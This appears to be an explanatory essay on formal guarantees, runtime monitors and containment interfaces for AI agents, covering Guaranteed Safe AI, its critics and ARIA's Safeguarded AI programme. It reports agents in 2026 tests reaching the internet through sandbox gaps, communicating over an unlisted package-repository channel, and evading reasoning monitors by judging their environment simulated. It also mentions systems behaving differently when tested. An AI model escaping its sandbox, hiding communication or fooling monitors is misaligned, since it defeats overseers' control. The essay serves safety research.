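A monitor's sensitivity depends on what it records. In *Alignment Monitoring*, Henzinger, Kueffner and colleagues (2025) score how well a model predicts each next state and estimate the average score. Their monitor takes about 260 microseconds per step, even with a million possible next states. But an average can hide an error. Suppose a model predicts that a robot's moves succeed 75% of the time, but wind makes moves to the right succeed 95% of the time and moves to the left 55%. If the robot moves equally often in both directions, the overall success rate is still 75%. A monitor that records the direction, as Kurečka and colleagues propose, can detect the wind.

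Henzinger and colleagues also let the user give more weight to important transitions, such as an exit from a group of states that is inescapable in the model. A sandbox, the closed environment in which a test agent runs, is such a group.

"No internet access" is a suitable assumption to monitor because a single reply from a public address contradicts it. Anthropic discovered its fourth incident, from January, only in August. It then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and found no further cases of similar severity. The message board would have been harder to detect, because a log that recorded only "agent used the package repository" would have shown nothing unusual.

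The monitor also needs evidence that the agent can't explain away. Anthropic tested new monitors that read agents' reasoning after a run. These monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the agent's reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated.

Silence from a monitor doesn't prove that the model is right, because B may be saving its unlisted action for an important task.

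### The case for guarantees based on a world model

Researchers disagree about whether such gaps make formal guarantees for AI useless. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), the paper at the centre of the dispute, proposes that developers of dangerous AI systems supply three things: a world model that describes how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification in the world model. A probabilistic model checker is one possible verifier.

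Dalrymple and colleagues' main argument is that testing can't establish safety in situations unlike the tests. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. A system might also recognise a test and behave differently during it. They compare AI with bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but better theory helped reduce the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

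Under their definition, the world model should cover all potential future effects relevant to the specification and, where feasible, overestimate what could happen. In the 2026 tests, a world model that assumed the isolation worked would have failed this requirement.

### The critics' case

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues that a proof covers only a system of symbols, not the physical world. Engineers formally verified software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but proved nothing about the landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and according to one analysis, software accounts for about 20% of the risk. By those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from 50% to about 40%.

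Dickson also considers the most serious threats too complex to model. He argues that to prove a new virus harmless, researchers would have to simulate years of its effects on a whole human body. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell.

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the software developer Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that a world model only shifts the problem to showing that the model matches reality. He would rather spend the time on threat modelling, which means asking directly what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't be a problem.

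The 2026 incidents support the critics' claim that modelling is difficult. The test environments were software, far simpler than a human body, yet the companies were wrong about basic facts such as whether the internet was reachable. But the alternatives also failed. Anthropic found no sign of such severe misbehaviour in its pre-release tests, and a threat modeller, like someone building a game, would have had to think of the unlisted channel.

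### Conservative models and backup controllers

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* accepts that every guarantee is about a model, but argues that the model can be accurate without being exact. For example, a model can include an upper limit of 50 degrees on a temperature without predicting its value. A proof that works for every temperature below 50 then applies to the real system as long as the real temperature stays below 50. Its proposal for the virus is to check only whether any of the virus's proteins could let it enter a human cell. This would reject some useful gene therapies, but it would avoid simulating a whole body.

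A conservative model of Anthropic's tests would have let an opponent decide whether the internet connection was open. The check would then have failed before launch, and Anthropic could have added another barrier. This works for facts the modeller is unsure about, but it wouldn't have helped with the package repository unless someone had suspected that agents could use it to communicate.

The reply also recommends a runtime monitor that switches to a simpler, trusted controller when observations contradict the model. The verifier then only needs to prove, a few steps ahead, that the backup can still bring the system to safety. This suits a power grid, where the backup can restore a safe state, better than an agent with internet access, because stopping the agent doesn't undo a break-in or recall stolen data.

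Without promising zero risk, the reply recommends the approach for well-understood systems such as electricity grids and supply chains. It advises against the approach for chatbots because natural language is too open-ended. Agents that coordinate by exchanging free text pose the same problem.

### Restricted interfaces

The owner can avoid modelling an agent's text by restricting what the text can cause. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) proves properties of the software between an AI system and the outside world. It assumes that the AI may request any action on a fixed list, in any order, and shows that the software never carries out a forbidden action. The setup resembles a game in which the agent is the opponent, but the proof needs no probabilities or assumptions about the agent's beliefs or aims.

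The method was applied to PocketFlow, a small framework for building agents, and a proof checker confirmed the result. The proof covers rules such as which files an agent may delete, but it can't establish that what the agent writes is true.

The guarantee also requires that every outside effect pass through the verified interface, a condition Moon and Varshney call "effect exclusivity". An unnoticed internet connection or a shared repository can violate it. Moon and Varshney recommend also running the agent in a sandbox to limit the damage from anything that bypasses the interface. In the 2026 incidents, however, the isolation had gaps.

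The interface also needs to be narrow. If one of the listed actions is "run this command", a proof that the software handles the request correctly guarantees little about what the command will do.

### Where the research stands

Safeguarded AI, a programme run by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), set out in 2024 to show that AI can work under mathematical safety guarantees. It also aimed to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper". In May 2026, Ammann reported in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international agreement had become less likely. The programme, which ends in late 2027, now focuses on tools for building and checking formal models, with cybersecurity as the first application.

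ARIA had already cancelled a plan to fund specialised AI for this work. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explains that he expected general AI systems to acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA moved the plan's £18 million to the tools, which it wants to extend to systems with several agents.

Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall, a program that controls traffic between networks. An earlier US programme cited by Ammann provides some evidence that such narrow guarantees hold up in practice. Its verified software withstood sustained attacks by testers, including on a manned helicopter. But a verified firewall would enforce whatever rules its owner gave it, so it would not by itself prevent a misconfiguration like the one in Anthropic's tests.

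Progress on world models is slower. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists verifiable world models as a research goal but notes they "remain challenging to construct". *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn such models from experience in a form that a verifier can analyse. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) points out that someone would still have to check a learned model against reality.

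*AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* (Gopinath, 2026) proves that checks on the parts of a layered system can be combined into a guarantee for the whole system, and applies the result to supervised teams of AI agents. The proof checker Lean has confirmed the main theorem. Engineers would still have to prove that a running system's software and its effects on the outside world match the model before they could apply the theorem to it.
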